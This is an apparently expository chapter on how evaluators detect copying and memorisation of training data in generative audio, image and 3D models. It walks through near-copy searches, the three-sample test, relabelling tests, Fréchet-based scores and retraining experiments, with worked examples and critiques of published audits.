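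Text that matches nothing in the training set is not necessarily good evidence of generalisation, because nonsense can also be novel. For *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), Saakyan, Kim and colleagues had 26 professional writers rate expressions from stories by people and language models. They measured each expression's novelty by its overlap with the training data. For the most novel quarter of expressions, about 91% of the ratings did not class the expression as creative, meaning original and sensible in context. In the two open models they studied, more novel expressions were less likely to fit their context.

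### Copies of sound effects in TANGO

Bralios and colleagues compared the mel spectrogram with CLAP on three versions of TANGO. The version trained on 1,000 clips copied almost everything, and the mel spectrogram separated its copies more clearly from ordinary matches than CLAP did. With more training clips, copies became rarer and the search became much less efficient:

| Training clips | Outputs flagged by each descriptor | Confirmed with mel | Confirmed with CLAP |
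|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 178 | 31 | 28 |
| About 45,000 | 2,278 | About a dozen | Slightly fewer |

For the full training set, a listener had to reject roughly 190 pairs for every near-copy found. Playing both clips in each of 2,278 pairs once takes about 13 hours.

The mel spectrogram found 31 near-copies from the 5,000-clip model and CLAP found 28, but only two appeared on both lists. Together they found 57, so the mel spectrogram missed at least 26 near-copies and CLAP missed at least 29. Searching with either descriptor alone would have found only about half of the known copies.

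There were probably others that both missed. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from two independent rounds of trapping by multiplying the two catches and dividing by the number of animals caught twice. If the two rounds here were also independent, the same method gives 31 × 28 / 2 = 434 near-copies, or almost 9% of the model's outputs, compared with the 57 that the search confirmed.

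That estimate is very rough, because a count of two is compatible with anything from about 120 to 3,600. The descriptors are also not independent. The mel spectrogram matches patterns of energy and CLAP matches kinds of sound, so a copy that is easy to detect with one may be very hard to detect with the other. This would make 434 too high, while copies that neither descriptor can detect would make it too low. It is safest to treat 57 as a minimum, which a third descriptor would probably have raised.

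### An audit of generated instrument parts

In October 2026 Kim and colleagues published one of the most detailed audits of a music generator so far. Their model, MixAudio, generates parts for single instruments. Its input is a prompt, a one- or two-second recording that sets the instrument's sound, and usually an accompaniment that the new part has to fit. They searched the training set for near-copies of 994 generated parts for melodic instruments. Half of these parts were generated from inputs the model had trained on and half from inputs set aside for validation.

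The search used four detectors: musicDNA, CLEWS, CLAP and MERT. Each detector's threshold was its 25th-highest score among the 497 validation outputs. Together, the detectors flagged 171 of the 994 parts.

Three listeners then judged every flagged part. They heard the generated part, the training part the detector had retrieved, and the full recording the prompt came from. They could play each one alone or within its accompaniment, and did not know which detector had flagged the generated part. They asked whether the retrieved part duplicated the prompt's recording, whether the two compositions were the same, and whether the shared material was just commonplace, such as a standard chord progression. For the last question, they considered whether reusing the material would raise concerns about plagiarism.

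Because different detectors sometimes retrieved different training parts, there were 213 pairs to judge. All three listeners chose the same category for 84% of the pairs and agreed on whether the pair was a copy for 90%. A majority vote settled most disagreements, and the listeners resolved the five three-way splits together.

In 31 of the 32 confirmed near-copies, the training set contained a second registration of the recording that supplied the prompt, usually because a producer had delivered the same music twice under different contracts. The other was a near-copy of a recording that was not among the inputs.

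Kim and colleagues used these judgments to score the four detectors and the two token tests. Recall is the share of the 32 near-copies that a detector flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were near-copies:

| Detector | Parts flagged | Near-copies found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| musicDNA | 59 | 29 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| CLEWS | 60 | 22 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| MERT | 49 | At least 7 | At least 0.22 | At least 0.14 |
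| CLAP | 56 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| MusicLM-style token test | 34 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| MusicGen-style token test | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap in recall between the two version-recognition models and the rest is too large to be chance. The gap between musicDNA and CLEWS is less certain because, with only 32 near-copies, their 95% intervals overlap, at about 0.76 to 0.97 for musicDNA and 0.51 to 0.82 for CLEWS.

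These recall figures are also too optimistic, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because listeners heard only the parts that at least one of the four detectors had flagged. If the unflagged parts contained another 32 near-copies, musicDNA's recall would be 29/64, or 0.45. The token tests are at a further disadvantage, because listeners would never have heard a copy that only those tests could find.

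Most of the authors work for Neutune, the company in Seoul behind the generator and musicDNA, and the three listeners are authors too. They so had an interest in finding few copies and in seeing musicDNA win. Hiding the detectors' names reduces the risk of bias, and CLEWS, which other researchers built, came second with a similar approach. But a test with outside listeners would be more convincing, especially for borderline questions such as whether a melody is commonplace.

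### How rare the copies were

Kim and colleagues conclude that their model rarely reproduces training music beyond its recorded inputs. The finding is reasonable for their purpose, which was to learn whether a record of the inputs would list everyone whose music an output contains. It is weaker evidence about how much the model memorises.

When the input came from the training set, they left every part of its track out of the search, because its owner was already on record. But a model that has memorised its training data is most likely to reproduce the part that belonged to the input, as the optimal denoiser would with a unique prompt. The search could detect such a copy only if the same recording was also in the training set under another track. This may be why almost all the confirmed cases were duplicates.

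It is unclear whether the model memorised the duplicates. The prompt lasted one or two seconds and the sections ran for up to 40 seconds, so a close match throughout a long section might suggest memorisation. But many instrument parts repeat a short pattern, which a model could continue from the prompt alone. Prompts from recordings outside the training set would provide a baseline. If those outputs match the rest of the original recordings just as closely, the model can produce such matches without memorisation.

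Duplicates in the training set also raised the threshold. Of the 25 validation outputs that musicDNA flagged, nine matched duplicates and took up places at the top of the ranking. The higher threshold may have hidden weaker matches. Real held-out recordings, with duplicates removed, would have been a better basis for the threshold.

Finally, the sample was small. One unexplained copy among 497 outputs generated from training inputs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.1%, even if the search missed nothing. The audit also left out bass, drums and vocals. Modrzejewski and colleagues say such tests give evidence of reproduction under a particular protocol, and warn against treating them as proof that a model can never reproduce protected material.

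### Earlier audits of music generators

Kim and colleagues also compared how the developers of six earlier music generators had checked for copying:

| System | Searched the training set | Method | Threshold | Listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jukebox (2020) | No | Listening | Listeners' judgment | Yes |
| MusicLM (2023) | No | Audio tokens | Set on pairs known not to match | No |
| MusicGen (2023) | No | Audio tokens | 80% identical | No |
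| Stable Audio 2 (2024) | Yes | CLAP | Chosen by hand | Yes |
| Stable Audio Open (2025) | Yes | CLAP | Chosen by hand | Yes |
| YuE (2026) | Yes | Version recognition | None, compared distributions | No |

None of the six combined a search of the training set with a calibrated threshold and listening. For the first three, the developers gave the model the start of a training recording and compared its continuation only with the rest of that recording. This test can show that a model continues a known piece from memory, but it can't detect copying from any other piece.

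The two Stable Audio checks followed a better procedure but relied on CLAP, which found only one of the 32 near-copies in the 2026 audit. This does not prove that the checks missed copies. CLAP found almost as many copies as the mel spectrogram did in TANGO's sound effects, where the kind of sound matters more than the melody. But for music, finding no copies with CLAP alone is weak evidence that a model does not copy compositions.

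### Planting copies to test a search

To measure recall properly, an evaluator needs copies whose number and location are known in advance. In *Towards Assessing Data Replication in Music Generation with Music Similarity Metrics* (2024), Batlle-Roca, Liao and colleagues made such copies by inserting pieces of one song into another. They used 30-second excerpts from six genres, including techno, dub and bolero. The inserted piece lasted between 1.5 and 15 seconds, or 5% to 50% of the excerpt, and began at a random point. They made 4,000 altered excerpts for each genre and length, 120,000 in total.

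They tested five measures of similarity:

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CoverID | Melody and harmony | Detected copying from 10%, and from 5% in three genres |
| CLAP | Descriptors from a music version of CLAP | Detected copying from 5% and rose with the amount |
| DEfNet | Descriptors trained for music similarity | Detected copying from 5% and rose with the amount |
| KL divergence | The labels that a sound classifier assigns | Differed from the baseline but hardly distinguished amounts |
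| Fréchet Audio Distance | Distributions of descriptors | Failed, with the baseline appearing more similar |

They built the first four into MiRA, a free tool that compares a model's outputs with its training data. They recommend adding a control group of related songs that the model wasn't trained on.

CLAP's success here doesn't contradict its failure in the 2026 audit, because the tasks were different. Batlle-Roca and colleagues inserted unaltered audio, so the copied passage kept its original timbre. They also tested whether copying changed the scores of a whole group, which is much easier than picking out one copy.

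The study compared 4,000 pairs containing a copy with a baseline of 160,000 pairs, enough to make an average shift of only about 0.03 standard deviations statistically significant. Even a shift three times as large would be nearly useless for finding individual copies, because at a threshold that 1% of unrelated pairs pass, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations would raise the share of copies that pass to only about 1.3%. The study does not report how many individual copies a given threshold would find.

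The baseline was also not perfectly matched. It compared the reference songs with one another, while the altered excerpts were based on a different set of songs from the same genre. There was no comparison between the reference songs and this second set with nothing inserted. The mismatch may help explain an odd result for dub, where KL divergence, which is lower for more similar music, was higher for the pairs with copies (0.862) than for the baseline (0.757).

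Batlle-Roca and colleagues acknowledge that real models may alter what they copy, for example by changing the pitch or adding reverberation. An evaluator could adapt their method by passing the planted copies through the model's decoder, shifting some in time or pitch, and mixing them with the outputs before the search. The listeners should not know which pairs contain planted copies.

Suppose listeners confirm that a search found 80 of 100 planted copies and four real ones among 10,000 outputs. If real copies are as easy to find as planted ones, the best estimate of the number of real copies is 4/0.8, or five. If the same search found no real copies in 1,000 outputs, the 95% upper limit on the copying rate would be about 3/(1,000 × 0.8), or 0.4%. If the search could find only 3% of planted copies, that limit would be about 10%.

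## Testing whether outputs lie closer to the training set than new data does

A search for near-copies examines outputs one at a time, so it can miss a model whose outputs are all slightly too close to the training data. To detect this, an evaluator has to know how close real new data would be, because it also lies near the training set.

How close new data lies to the training set depends largely on the amount of training data. If voice onset times are spread evenly between 20 and 60 milliseconds, a new recording is on average about 2 milliseconds from its nearest neighbour among 10 training values, and about 0.02 milliseconds from its nearest neighbour among 1,000. Model outputs that were typically 0.02 milliseconds from the training data would therefore be suspicious with 10 training values but normal with 1,000.

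### The three-sample test

Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, compare a training set, a held-out set and a set of outputs. They measure the distance from each output, and from each held-out example, to its nearest neighbour in the training set. They then estimate

Δ = Pr(an output's distance is greater than a held-out example's distance)

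If the model has learned the source perfectly, its outputs are like new data and Δ is 1/2. A lower value means outputs tend to be closer to the training set than new data is, which Meehan and colleagues interpret as copying. A higher value suggests the model fits the source poorly.

To estimate Δ, the evaluator compares every output with every held-out example and counts the pairs in which the output is farther from the training set. This count is called U. With held-out distances of 3, 5 and 8 and output distances of 1, 4 and 6, U is 3 out of 9 pairs, so the estimate of Δ is 1/3. The Mann-Whitney test, a standard statistical method, then converts U into a score:

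Z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12)

Here m is the number of outputs and n the number of held-out examples. If the two sets of distances come from the same distribution, the average of U is mn/2, and the square root is its standard deviation. With more than about 20 examples in each set, Z then roughly follows a standard normal distribution.

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 outputs and 1,000 held-out recordings, and U is 400,000. The expected value of U is 500,000 and its standard deviation is about 12,913, so Z is about −7.7, and a score that low would almost never occur by chance.

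Z depends on the sample size as well as the amount of copying, so it does not measure copying on its own. With 100 examples in each set and the same proportion of pairs, U would be 4,000 and Z only −2.4. The estimate of Δ would be 0.4 in both cases, so it is worth reporting alongside Z. Different kinds of copying can still give the same Δ. A value of 0.4 could mean that 20% of the outputs are exact copies and the rest lie as far from the training set as new data does, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or that no outputs are exact copies but all of them are a little too close to the training set.

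A model may copy some kinds of example and generate others badly. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the data into cells of similar examples and compute Z in each. They average these Z values into a summary score, C_T, weighting each cell by its share of the held-out data and leaving out cells with too few outputs.

One of their models, trained on handwritten digits, had a Z of −8.54 in one cell and +3.30 in another. If these were the only cells and had equal weights, C_T would be their average, −2.62. The individual values are more informative because they show where to look for copies. For a perfect model and k cells of equal weight, the standard deviation of C_T is about 1/√k, so a C_T of −1 is unremarkable with one cell but four standard deviations below zero with 16.

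### What the test found

Meehan and colleagues first tested C_T on a simple model that picks a random training example and adds noise of a chosen width. With very little noise, every output is a near-copy. On two-dimensional points, C_T was close to zero at the width that best fitted the data and fell sharply at smaller widths. Several standard quality measures hardly changed as the model moved from a good fit to outright copying.

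The results were less exact for handwritten digits, which the team reduced to 64 numbers each. The test classed the best-fitting version of the simple model as copying slightly. C_T was more negative for larger variational autoencoders, which are networks that learn to compress and reconstruct examples.

They also tested BigGAN, a large GAN, on photographs of coffee, soap bubbles and schooners. C_T was negative at nearly every setting, although the outputs had been rated broadly similar to real photographs on a common quality measure. This evidence is weaker because there were only 50 held-out photographs per class, enough for just three cells. Two cells that they present as examples of copying had Z values of −1.46 and −1.00. Chance alone would produce values at least that low about 7% and 16% of the time, respectively.

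### When copies and poor outputs cancel out

The overall test can miss even exact copies. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are exact copies, with a distance of zero. They are never farther from the training set than a held-out example. If each of the other outputs is farther away than a held-out example with probability 5/9, then

Δ = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 5/9 = 1/2

The average Z is zero, as it would be for a perfect model, even though 100 of every 1,000 outputs are exact copies. Dividing the data into cells helps only if the copies and the poor outputs fall into different cells.

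Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, avoid this problem by examining the area around each training example separately. They count an output as a copy of a training example if there is a ball centred on that example that meets three conditions:

- The output lies inside the ball.
- The ball contains at least λ times as large a share of the outputs as of real data.
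- The ball contains at most a share γ of real data.

The evaluator chooses λ and γ. Suppose λ is 20 and γ is 0.025%. If a ball around one recording contains 0.01% of real recordings and 0.5% of the outputs, the ratio is 50, which exceeds λ, and every output inside counts as a copy. A ball with 1% of real recordings and 30% of the outputs has a ratio of 30, but it doesn't qualify because 1% is above γ. That model produces too much of a common type of sound, but it need not be copying any particular recording.

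The data-copy rate is the share of all outputs that count as copies. In the cancellation example it would be 10%, if none of the poor outputs also met the conditions.

To compare this method with the three-sample test, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used 2,000 training points in the shape of two half-moons. They built a model that copied 20 of these points with tiny random shifts. The rest of its outputs were new points with much larger shifts, which hid the copies from the three-sample test. For that test, they took the lowest Z in any cell. The table gives the median p-value over ten runs:

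| Method | Perfect model | 10% copies | 20% copies | 30% copies | 40% copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-copy rate | 1.000 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |
| Three-sample test, 1 cell | 0.541 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.858 | 0.026 |
| Three-sample test, 5 cells | 0.113 | 0.976 | 0.780 | 0.081 | 0.007 |
| Three-sample test, 20 cells | 0.035 | 0.279 | 0.093 | 0.005 | Below 0.001 |

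More cells made the three-sample test more sensitive, but part of the apparent improvement came from picking the lowest p-value among the cells. With 20 cells, even the perfect model's lowest p-value had a median of 0.035, about the same as the median of 0.034 expected for the smallest of 20 random p-values. An evaluator who searches for the worst cell therefore has to correct for the number of cells.

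The data-copy rate depends on a strong assumption about the source. The balls are usually so small that they contain few or no training examples besides the one at the centre, so the evaluator cannot measure their share of real data directly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measure a larger ball and scale the result down, assuming that the share is proportional to the radius raised to the power k, where k is the number of dimensions in which the data really varies. If k is 2 and a ball of radius 1 contains 1% of the data, they estimate that a ball of radius 0.1 contains 0.01%.

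Small errors in this calculation become very large when there are many dimensions. Reducing the radius by a fifth divides the estimated share by about 70,000 if k is 50, and by about 7,500 if k is 40. The experiment used only two dimensions, so its clear results may not carry over to audio.

Real collections can also violate the assumption. Several AudioCaps clips share an intro sound, for example, so real data is concentrated around it, and scaling down from a larger ball could greatly underestimate how common the sound is. The method could then count the intro as a copy even if the model produced it exactly as often as it appears in new clips. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because for any detection method there are sources irregular enough to require an arbitrarily large training set, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove.

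Their definition also misses copies that a model has transformed. They describe an image generator that applies a colour filter to its training pictures. Every output is a copy, but its pixel values are far from the original's. The three-sample test has the same weakness, so both methods depend on a descriptor that ignores such changes.

### A baseline for typical outputs

A more basic objection to the three-sample test is that a model can fail it without having seen the training set. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, show this with random points in ten dimensions. They drew 200 training points and 200 held-out points from the same bell-shaped distribution. Their models drew 500 outputs from bell-shaped distributions of different widths, without using the training points. Another model copied 20% of its outputs from the training set.

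| Model | Average distance, outputs | Average distance, held-out points | Z | p-value of Majhi and Bagchi's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow, no copying | 1.77 | 2.14 | −9.8 | 0.91 |
| Correct width, no copying | 2.18 | 2.14 | +0.7 | 0.74 |
| Too wide, no copying | 2.69 | 2.14 | +10.3 | 0.79 |
| Correct width, 20% copies | 1.80 | 2.14 | −3.7 | 0.0005 |

The narrow model has a lower Z than the model that really copies because its outputs stay near the centre of the distribution, where real points are densest. They are therefore close to both training and held-out points. A speech model that produced only average, clearly pronounced vowels could have a very negative Z for the same reason.

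This may also explain part of the BigGAN result. The researchers varied a limit on how far the network's random inputs could stray from typical values. C_T was most clearly negative when the limit kept the outputs typical, so the scores may reflect a lack of variety as well as copying.

The three-sample test uses a perfect model as its baseline, and any difference from the real distribution can affect the result. The baseline that Majhi and Bagchi use is a model that has no preference for its training examples over other examples from the same source. Such a model can be too narrow, too noisy or otherwise poor. Their test works as follows:

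1. Choose a statistic, such as the share of outputs whose nearest real example is in the training set.
2. Pool the training examples with an equal number of held-out examples.
3. Randomly label half of the pool "training" and half "held-out", and recompute the statistic. Repeat this many times.
4. Add one to the number of relabellings that give a value at least as high as the real labels, and divide by the number of relabellings plus one. The result is the p-value.

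Suppose 12 of 1,999 relabellings match or exceed the real value. The p-value is then 13/2,000, or 0.0065.

The test is exact because, if the outputs don't depend on which examples were in the training set, the real labels are equivalent to another random assignment, so their statistic has at most a 5% chance of ranking in the top 5%. This holds for any statistic, descriptor or sample size, and doesn't require a normal distribution. But as in dataset inference, the two sets must be comparable, and the evaluator can guarantee this only by splitting one pool at random.

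Relabelling also accounts for outputs that cluster around a few real examples. In one of Majhi and Bagchi's experiments, a GAN trained on 50 images produced 500 outputs, of which 83.6% were nearer to a training image than to a held-out one. If the outputs were independent coin tosses, this would be 15 standard deviations above 50%. The exact p-value from relabelling was 0.011, which is much weaker evidence. With so few real images, many outputs must share a nearest neighbour, so changing one image's label can change the result for a whole group of outputs.

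Speech recordings by the same person also resemble one another. If the original split was by speaker, the evaluator should relabel whole speakers rather than individual recordings. Having few independent groups limits how small the p-value can be, as with Sinha and Chavan's four pools of whale recordings. With three training speakers and three held-out speakers, it cannot fall below 1/20.

### Separating near-copies from memorised traces

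Majhi and Bagchi tested 29 models trained on sets of 50 to 50,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. Four of the models copied heavily, with at least a fifth of their outputs almost identical to a training image. Another 24 copied almost nothing, and one was too close to call. The team compared several statistics at the 5% level:

| Statistic | Baseline | Heavy copiers detected (of 4) | Other models flagged (of 24) |
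|---|---|---|---|
| Z | Normal distribution | 4 | 10 |
| Z | Relabelling | 4 | 5 |
| Share of outputs nearest to a training image | Relabelling | 4 | 7 |
| Number of near-copies | Relabelling | 4 | 0 |

The last statistic counts the outputs very close to a training image and subtracts the number very close to a held-out image. "Very close" means within a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images.

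The nearest-image statistic flagged seven of the 24 models. At the 5% level, chance alone would flag about one. Most of the other flagged models probably do favour their training images without reproducing them, so they show a memorised trace. Training a second model on different examples is another way to look for such a trace.

An evaluator can therefore use the same relabelling procedure to test two claims. The nearest-image statistic tests whether the outputs depend on particular training examples at all, and the count of near-copies tests whether the model reproduces those examples. The GAN with 50 training images failed the first test but passed the second.

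Counting near-copies is also more sensitive when there are only a few of them. The team took 500 outputs from a model that copied nothing and replaced some with slightly noisy training images. With ten copies, the count detected copying in every trial, while Z and the nearest-image statistic needed about 50.

Majhi and Bagchi recommend a more elaborate statistic, based on the overlap between small balls around the outputs and around the training images. It is roughly the number of different training images the model copied. For one model, 401 of 500 outputs were copies of 128 images, and the estimate was 116. The statistic is less sensitive than the simple count to the exact definition of "very close", but it flagged one of the 24 other models, while the simple count flagged none. The paper gives little reason to prefer it for deciding whether a model copies at all.

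The evidence that the 24 models copied almost nothing is also less complete for the largest training sets, because the team compared outputs with at most 2,000 training images. For the models trained on 50,000 images, that is 4% of the training set, so the team would have missed copies of the other 96%.

### Testing individual training examples

Majhi and Bagchi also tested images individually, because a significant result for a whole model doesn't show which examples the model copied. They used 61 images that earlier researchers believed the image generator Stable Diffusion had memorised. For each image, they entered prompts known to trigger it and took the median similarity between the outputs and the image.

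The similarity between those outputs and random other images does not work as a baseline, because the prompt describes the image. An output for "a dog barking over a siren" will resemble a training clip with that caption more than random clips, even without copying. When the team tried this baseline on 2,365 images believed not to be memorised, it wrongly identified 596 as copied.

The similarity between a suspected image and the outputs from its caption should be compared with the same measure for other captions and their own images. The team chose 300 captions of images believed not to be memorised, generated 12 outputs from each, and measured how similar the outputs were to the captioned image. The p-value for a suspected image is (1 + the number of control images that score at least as high) / 301.

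Another shortcut is to pool one output from each of many captions and draw random groups from the pool. This hides real differences between captions and makes ordinary similarities look extreme. The median similarity of such groups had a standard deviation of 0.016, compared with 0.050 when each group came from one caption. With this shortcut, the test identified 47 of the 61 suspected images as copied.

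With the correct baseline, the team identified 36 images at a false-discovery rate of 5%, meaning that on average no more than 5% of these should be errors. The other 25 may still be copies, because the median similarity detects images that the model reproduces in at least about half of its outputs but misses occasional copies. When the team instead used the highest similarity among 12 outputs, and treated the controls the same way, it identified about 46 images.

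The choice of test matters when developers try to prevent copying. With one method of altering the prompts, the median test identified none of the 36 images. A simpler rule, which flags an image if any output's similarity to it exceeds a fixed threshold, still flagged 21, down from 39. The alteration had greatly reduced typical copying, but some copies probably remained.

Nobody split the suspected and control images at random before training, so these results assume that the two groups are otherwise comparable. In a related test of the whole model, Z was significant even for outputs from control prompts. The two groups may therefore differ in ways unrelated to copying.

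### Why a good quality score does not rule out copying

Developers often report a single score for how closely outputs match real data. The most common is the Fréchet distance. For images it is usually called the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), after Inception, the network that supplies the descriptors. It compares the average descriptor and the spread of the descriptors in two sets:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

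μ₁ and μ₂ are the average descriptors. The matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how much the numbers in the descriptors vary and how they vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower values are better. If each descriptor is a single number, the formula becomes the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

Suppose the training VOTs have an average of 58 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 19, while a large held-out set has an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 20. A model that returns the training set scores 0 against the training data and 2² + 1² = 5 against the held-out data. A model that produces new values with an average of 63 and a standard deviation of 22 scores 3² + 2² = 13 against the held-out data. Lower scores are better, so the model that copies does better against both the training data and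 the held-out data.

The same thing happens with real images. In *Feature Likelihood Divergence* (Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues, 2023), an imaginary copycat model that returned its CIFAR-10 training images scored better than the best real models, even against held-out images. Comparing outputs with held-out data is therefore not enough to detect copying if the score measures only how well the two sets match overall.

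FID can even improve as copying increases. In *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2026) simulated copying with MRI scans of brains, knees and spines. They replaced 5%, 15%, 30% or 45% of a set of held-out scans with training scans, some slightly altered. As the share of copies rose, FID against the training data fell, which would normally suggest better images. Maximum mean discrepancy, another measure of the difference between two distributions, also fell.

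The drop follows from the formula. If a share p of the set consists of random training scans, the expected difference between the two averages is multiplied by 1 − p, and its square by (1 − p)². With 45% copies, the first part of FID therefore falls by about 70%. The experiment shows how copies affect the scores, but not how often MRI generators produce them, because it did not involve a generative model.

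Deo and colleagues propose an index that scores each scan separately, by comparing its similarity to its nearest neighbour with the similarities between random halves of the training set. The index always ranked exact copies above new scans, but it did so only about 76% of the time for copies rotated by 5 degrees and about 73% of the time for mirrored copies. They also report that their index was many times more stable than C_T when they altered the copies. Part of that comparison means little, because it compares the standard deviations of two scores with different scales.

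*A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (Scardace, Puglisi and colleagues, 2025) instead reports the share of training scans that have at least one duplicate among the outputs. This share is easy to understand, but it can only rise as one generates more outputs, so comparing two models requires the same number of outputs from each.

### Do specialised memorisation scores work?

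Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, checked several scores on 41 image models. They also searched directly for copies among 100,000 outputs per model, using a distance ratio similar to those in near-copy searches. They found copies among the outputs of most models trained on CIFAR-10, but no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copying by models trained on three larger collections.

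They then compared these results with C_T and with AuthPct, the percentage of outputs classed as authentic. An output counts as authentic if it is farther from its nearest training example than that example is from its own nearest neighbour in the training set. In a controlled experiment, both scores responded when all the outputs became more faithful reconstructions of training images. On real models, C_T usually changed in the right direction as copying increased, but AuthPct was inconsistent.

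The most revealing check replaced the training set with test images the models had never seen. A score that measures memorisation should then change substantially, but both C_T and AuthPct stayed nearly the same, so they were mostly measuring something else. Stein and colleagues suspect that C_T responds mainly to a lack of variety and AuthPct to image quality. This agrees with Majhi and Bagchi's later findings for models that produce only typical outputs.

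Stein and colleagues recommend searching directly for copies, although this takes more work and requires carefully chosen settings. This is good advice for finding near-copies, but it doesn't help with a memorised trace. For that, an evaluator still needs to compare training and held-out data.

FID was not a reliable measure of quality either. More than 1,000 people judged whether images were real or generated. On three of the four image collections, they mistook diffusion models' images for real ones most often, yet FID often gave GANs better scores. Replacing FID's Inception network with the newer DINOv2 mostly fixed this, but a model that copies its training data can still score well, even with better image descriptors.

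Feature Likelihood Divergence (FLD) is an overall score meant to account for copying. Jiralerspong and colleagues centre a bell curve on each output and adjust the widths so that together the curves fit the training data as well as possible. An output that is almost identical to a training example gets a very narrow curve. In one dimension, the best width for fitting a single example at a distance of 0.01 is 0.01, and a curve that narrow gives practically no probability to a new example at a distance of 1. If many outputs are copies, the curves fit the held-out data badly and the score gets worse.

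The method also measures overfitting separately, as the FLD on training data minus the FLD on held-out data. A negative value means that the curves fit the training data better. Jiralerspong and colleagues gradually replaced good outputs with transformed copies of CIFAR-10 training images. This gap was the only measure that consistently detected the copies, although it changed less when the transformations were large. C_T also detected copies with all but the largest transformations, but only when they made up a substantial share of the outputs.

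A model can have a good overall FLD score even when its outputs lie closer to the training set than new data does, because FLD responds more to image quality and variety than to novelty. Among the models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, DiT-XL-2 had the best FLD (1.98) and also the most negative gap (−0.99), so the gap should be reported alongside the overall score. A negative gap does not prove copying, because Stein and colleagues found no clear pixel-level copies from DiT-XL-2, and fewer than 0.5% of its images were close reconstructions of training photographs.

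The same comparison included C_T, which failed to detect the near-copies that several of the CIFAR-10 models produced. Its values ranged from about +23 to +125 for the 23 models, which, taken literally, would mean that all of them produced images farther from the training data than new photographs are. The models' other outputs apparently masked the copies, as in the half-moons example.

### Using Z to compare models of 3D shapes

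Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, tried to keep poor outputs from distorting Z by comparing only models of similar quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet distance between test shapes and outputs from test prompts. One of their experiments shows that distance to the training data would have been misleading. After about 200,000 training steps, quality on test prompts stopped improving, but the outputs kept moving closer to the training data and Z kept falling.

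They measured the distance between shapes by comparing silhouettes from ten viewpoints. Of seven methods, this one was the best at finding training shapes that people considered nearly identical to the outputs. For five models that generate chairs, Z ranged from −7.02 to +9.25. The models with the lowest scores produced some obvious replicas, while the outputs of those with the highest scores looked new. For this comparison, though, they assumed that the models' quality was high instead of measuring it, so the +9.25 could partly reflect badly formed chairs.

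The scores are easier to interpret after converting them back to Δ. The chair experiment used 100 outputs and 100 held-out shapes, while a later experiment used 2,500 of each:

| Model and measure | Z | Estimated Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Chair model with the lowest score, silhouettes | −7.02 | 0.21 |
| Chair model with the highest score, silhouettes | +9.25 | 0.88 |
| Later model, silhouettes | −5.60 | 0.45 |
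| Later model, SSCD | +2.49 | 0.52 |
| Later model, DINOv2 | +15.70 | 0.63 |

The first model's outputs were far closer to its training data than new shapes were, whereas the difference in the later experiment was small. The Z values are still similar (−7.02 and −5.60) because the later experiment's large sample made its small difference highly significant.

The last three rows describe the same model, which appears either to copy its training data or to avoid it, depending on the descriptor. SSCD and DINOv2 are image networks that the team applied to pictures of the shapes. The results may differ because some descriptors place generated shapes farther from all real shapes, whether or not the model trained on them. Relabelling the training and held-out shapes would show, for each descriptor, whether the model's outputs are specifically close to its training data.

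## Retraining the model on split, reduced or incomplete data

The checks so far use one trained model. They can show that an output resembles a training example, or that the outputs as a whole are too close to the training set, but not what the model would have produced without a particular example. To find that out, an evaluator has to change the training data, retrain the model and see whether the output changes.

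Suppose a speech model produces "scan", and the only training recordings with those sounds in that order contain "this can". If a model retrained without these recordings produces "scan" just as often, the output didn't depend on them. If "scan" disappears, the output probably did depend on them, even if it didn't closely resemble any single recording. The evaluator needs to train several models with the recordings and several without them, because a new random seed alone can make a rare output disappear.

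Retraining detects dependence on particular examples much better than it detects artifacts. A whistle produced by the decoder will remain after almost any change to the training data, so an output that remains after retraining still has to pass the earlier checks.

### Two models trained on separate data

A diffusion model's output depends only on its starting noise, its denoiser and any noise added during sampling. Two models that have learned the same denoiser therefore turn the same noise into the same output, so an evaluator can compare them one output at a time.

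Suppose one model trains on voice onset times (VOTs) of 20 and 60 milliseconds and another on 30 and 50. If each model's denoiser is optimal for its training data, a noise sample that starts above the midpoint ends at 60 milliseconds in the first model and 50 in the second. The outputs differ because each model copies its own data. If both models had instead learned the full range that speakers use, the same noise might end at 47 in both.

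Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, introduced this test. They trained pairs of networks on non-overlapping sets of faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, after filtering out duplicates:

| Images per model | Outputs from the same noise |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Each model nearly copies one of its own training images |
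| 1,000 | Each output resembles a training image, with distortions |
| 100,000 | The two models produce nearly the same new face |

With 100,000 images each, the networks also denoised training and test images equally well. The match between the two networks' outputs is better evidence of generalisation than the equal errors, because it shows directly that training on a different set of images hardly changes the output.

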